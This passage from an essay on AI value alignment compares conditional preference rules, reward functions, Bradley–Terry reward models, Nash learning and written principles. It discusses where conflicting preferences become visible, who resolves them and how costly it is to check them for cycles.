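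Part of the criticism supports conditional rules over reward functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list CP-nets among the ways to model incomplete preferences, which a single number per outcome can't represent. They also deny that rationality requires a complete and coherent ranking of everything. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited area. An agent whose rules cover only code changes would be such a tool.

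The rest of the criticism also applies to the rules. "Large : ask > act" records the team's preference but not the reason for it, which was that a large change can break a lot. The team needs the reasons when its rules conflict, because it can't tell which rule should give way by counting rules or arrows. Somebody who knows that "act : large > small" was only meant to save time can see that it should give way to a rule that prevents damage.

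Replacing preferences with standards doesn't remove the conflict. "A good assistant asks before large changes" and "a good assistant doesn't waste reviewers' time" are also conditional rules, and they can form the same cycle. A consistency check works the same way whether ">" means "is preferred to" or "better meets the standards of the role". *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) supports the move towards standards and gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, but both professions accept principles such as autonomy and beneficence. An AI system in that hospital would still need a rule for when a patient's choice is bad for the patient.

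Li warns that the quality of negotiation depends on the institutions available to run it, and that it burdens the communities concerned with stating their values, so it could deepen existing inequalities. The strongest argument for it is that the people affected would settle the conflict openly, instead of leaving it to a solver or the mixture of training data.

### Where each approach leaves the conflict

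| Form of the objective | Where a conflict becomes visible | Who or what settles it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rules | in the preference graph, if somebody checks | the team, or the solver's tie-breaking | PSPACE-complete in general, fast for some sets |
| Utility or reward function | while the designer collects comparisons, if she does | whoever sets the numbers | none, since numbers can't form a cycle |
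| Bradley–Terry reward model | in the comparison data, before fitting | the sizes of the majorities and the choice of pairs | one pass through the comparisons |
| General preference model with Nash learning | in the fitted preferences | the equilibrium, often by mixing answers | comparing the fitted preferences for a given set of answers |
| Written principles | when models or judges disagree about a case | the model, each time it answers | no exact test; the 2025 stress test needed millions of answers |

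Checking comparison data for cycles takes little compute because each comparison is a single arrow that is already written down. A program can search a million of them in seconds. Checking formal rules takes a lot of compute because a few dozen rules can imply more arrows than any computer could list. But the check on comparison data covers only the answers that people compared, while the rules also apply to situations that nobody has seen yet.

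Before fitting a reward model, a developer could therefore search the comparisons for cycles and show the larger cycles to the people who made the comparisons.
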